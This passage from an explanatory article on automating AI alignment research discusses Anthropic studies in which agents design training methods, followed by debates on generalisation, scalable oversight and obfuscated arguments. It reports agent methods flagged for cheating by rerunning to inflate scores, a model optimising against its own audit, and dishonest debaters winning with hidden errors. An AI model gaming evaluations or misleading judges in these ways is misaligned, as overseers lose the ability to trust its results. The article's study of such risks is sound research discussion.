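- The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and didn't know that a further benchmark existed.
- Another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
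- The evaluator rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

For all ten failings, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The improvement remained when the team applied the agents' methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with the agents' methods also did better than the untrained models in almost every condition of an automated audit, in which one AI invents new situations to provoke the failing and an AI judge scores the response.

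The failings became less common but didn't disappear. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

The team also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failings, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the people after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts, so part of its lead may have been luck.

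A second AI check flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, mostly for repeating a run to try to get a better score. None of the 39 was the method the team reported for any failing.

The check on general abilities shows how accurate results can mislead. One of its three tests measured how well a model follows instructions, but it had only 200 questions, so the evaluator would reject a method only if its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed the check, yet scores on this test fell for every one of them, and for five the fall was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these falls could be chance, but ten out of ten suggests a real decline. Chen and colleagues report the falls and say that the check only rules out a collapse, but someone who saw only that all ten methods had passed would miss the decline.

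The study also relies heavily on one family of models. Claude models proposed the methods, checked them for cheating, and served as both tester and judge in the audit. If they share a blind spot, none of these checks would reveal it. The benchmarks that score answers by fixed rules help guard against this.

In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues came closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the audit with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had used the audit as its target, so the 65% probably overstates the model's alignment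 a little.

### What the agents left to people

Chen and colleagues chose these failings partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues. They argue that the work is comparatively safe to automate because a method's success is measured by a benchmark rather than judged by a person, who might be wrong. They add that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

People still had to decide whether the benchmarks measure deception or sycophancy well enough, and whether doing well on them is evidence of how a model will behave in use. These are the fuzzy judgements in the first step of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. The agents didn't have to make them, so the two studies don't show how well agents would do so.

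Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Africa took a similar view in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026). Africa expected AI to take over most of the technical work quickly, but didn't expect it to replace people within 18 months at turning vague concerns into precise questions or choosing which directions matter.

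If agents do the measurable work, people will have more time for these judgements. The risk grows if agents also begin to design the evaluations, because a flaw in a widely used measure affects every project that tries to score well on it, not just the result of one experiment.

### Training on tasks that people can check

If approval is a poor training signal for fuzzy research tasks, developers need another one. One option is to train a model on similar tasks whose answers people can check, and rely on *generalisation*, where the model applies what it has learned to new tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that would reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade such designs, but developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and check its predictions against the known results. An agent that predicts these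 results well may have learned what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly, and might design better experiments as a result.

Bowkis and colleagues have two objections. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict bad tests. Even if the tests are good, developers can't find out whether the ability has carried over, because that would require grading the experiment designs, which they couldn't do to begin with.

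The Anthropic studies illustrate the second objection. One of the two methods that Wen and colleagues tested failed when they moved it to programming, and they found out at once because the programming task had correct answers. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed on a single benchmark didn't generalise, and that using several different benchmarks helped. They could only learn this because they had a hidden benchmark to check against. On a hard-to-supervise task, researchers couldn't tell this kind of failure from a success.

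Some people in the industry expect that training models on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also make them good at fuzzy ones. For example, models already write well, even though writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers could train for it directly.

Irving's own experience has made him cautious. In about 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned fairly well to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that a much more capable model wouldn't make such a mistake. Irving accepted that generalisation may improve with ability, but he thinks companies rely on this too much. He expects AI to become good at many fuzzy tasks within a few years, as companies collect more data on them, but he doubts whether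 anyone will be able to tell when its judgement is wrong.

Two kinds of evidence would help. A theory of how models generalise might predict which abilities carry over, without anyone having to grade the final task. Researchers could also test agents on difficult research questions that people answered only after the agents' training data ended. Success would be encouraging, although the questions people have answered may be easier than those they haven't.

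### Breaking a judgement into easier parts

The other option is to help people judge better. Developers can choose and train reviewers carefully, or have them deliberate in a structured way, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for systems more capable than people. They put more weight on *scalable oversight*, methods that use AI to help people supervise AI. Many of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each system can attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the person may have to judge only that step.

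Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, a safety assessment might depend on how much an experiment with a deliberately misbehaving model tells us about the new agents. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate everything that relies on the experiment. Most existing methods assume that one person can answer each small question correctly.

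As Bowkis and colleagues say, this objection doesn't rule the approach out. Breaking up a question helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Cooper and colleagues' ratings of philosophical critiques offer some support, since a single critique seemed easier to judge than the position it attacked.

The second objection is harder to answer. Even if people judge every part correctly, somebody has to combine the judgements. In a debate about a mathematical proof this is simple, because one false step makes the proof invalid. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and they may depend on each other in ways nobody has noticed. In the example of the ten papers, a person could assess each paper perfectly and still underestimate the danger by a factor of 50. Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that handles this well.

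In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described a further problem, which researchers call *obfuscated arguments*. While he was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something must be wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

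If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong and the honest debater has no idea which, challenging a step at random will expose the mistake 1% of the time. Irving thinks the same problem could affect any method in which AI explains its work to people, and he knows of no good solution. Researchers can't tell from current models how serious the problem is, because the models can't sustain a debate for more than a few exchanges.

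Researchers can test these methods in cases where somebody knows the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that only experts can judge, and measuring how much a method improves the non-experts' answers. They also propose having one team use AI to hide errors in a set of research papers and another use AI to find them. A third proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read properly. Developers could score the agent by how well a second agent, given only the new studies, predicts the conclusions of the original ones.

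Irving and Jacob Pfau, another of the paper's authors, have since helped found an organisation that takes a different approach. Its announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, proposes combining experiments with mathematical theory, so that results face two different kinds of check. If each check independently catches 70% of false results, only 9% will pass both. AI is also good at writing proofs, which people don't have to judge by eye, unlike most research products. But the proofs will be about simplified models of AI, so someone will still have to decide how far they apply to a real system. The founders aren't confident that automated research will succeed in time, even if none of the AI involved is scheming.
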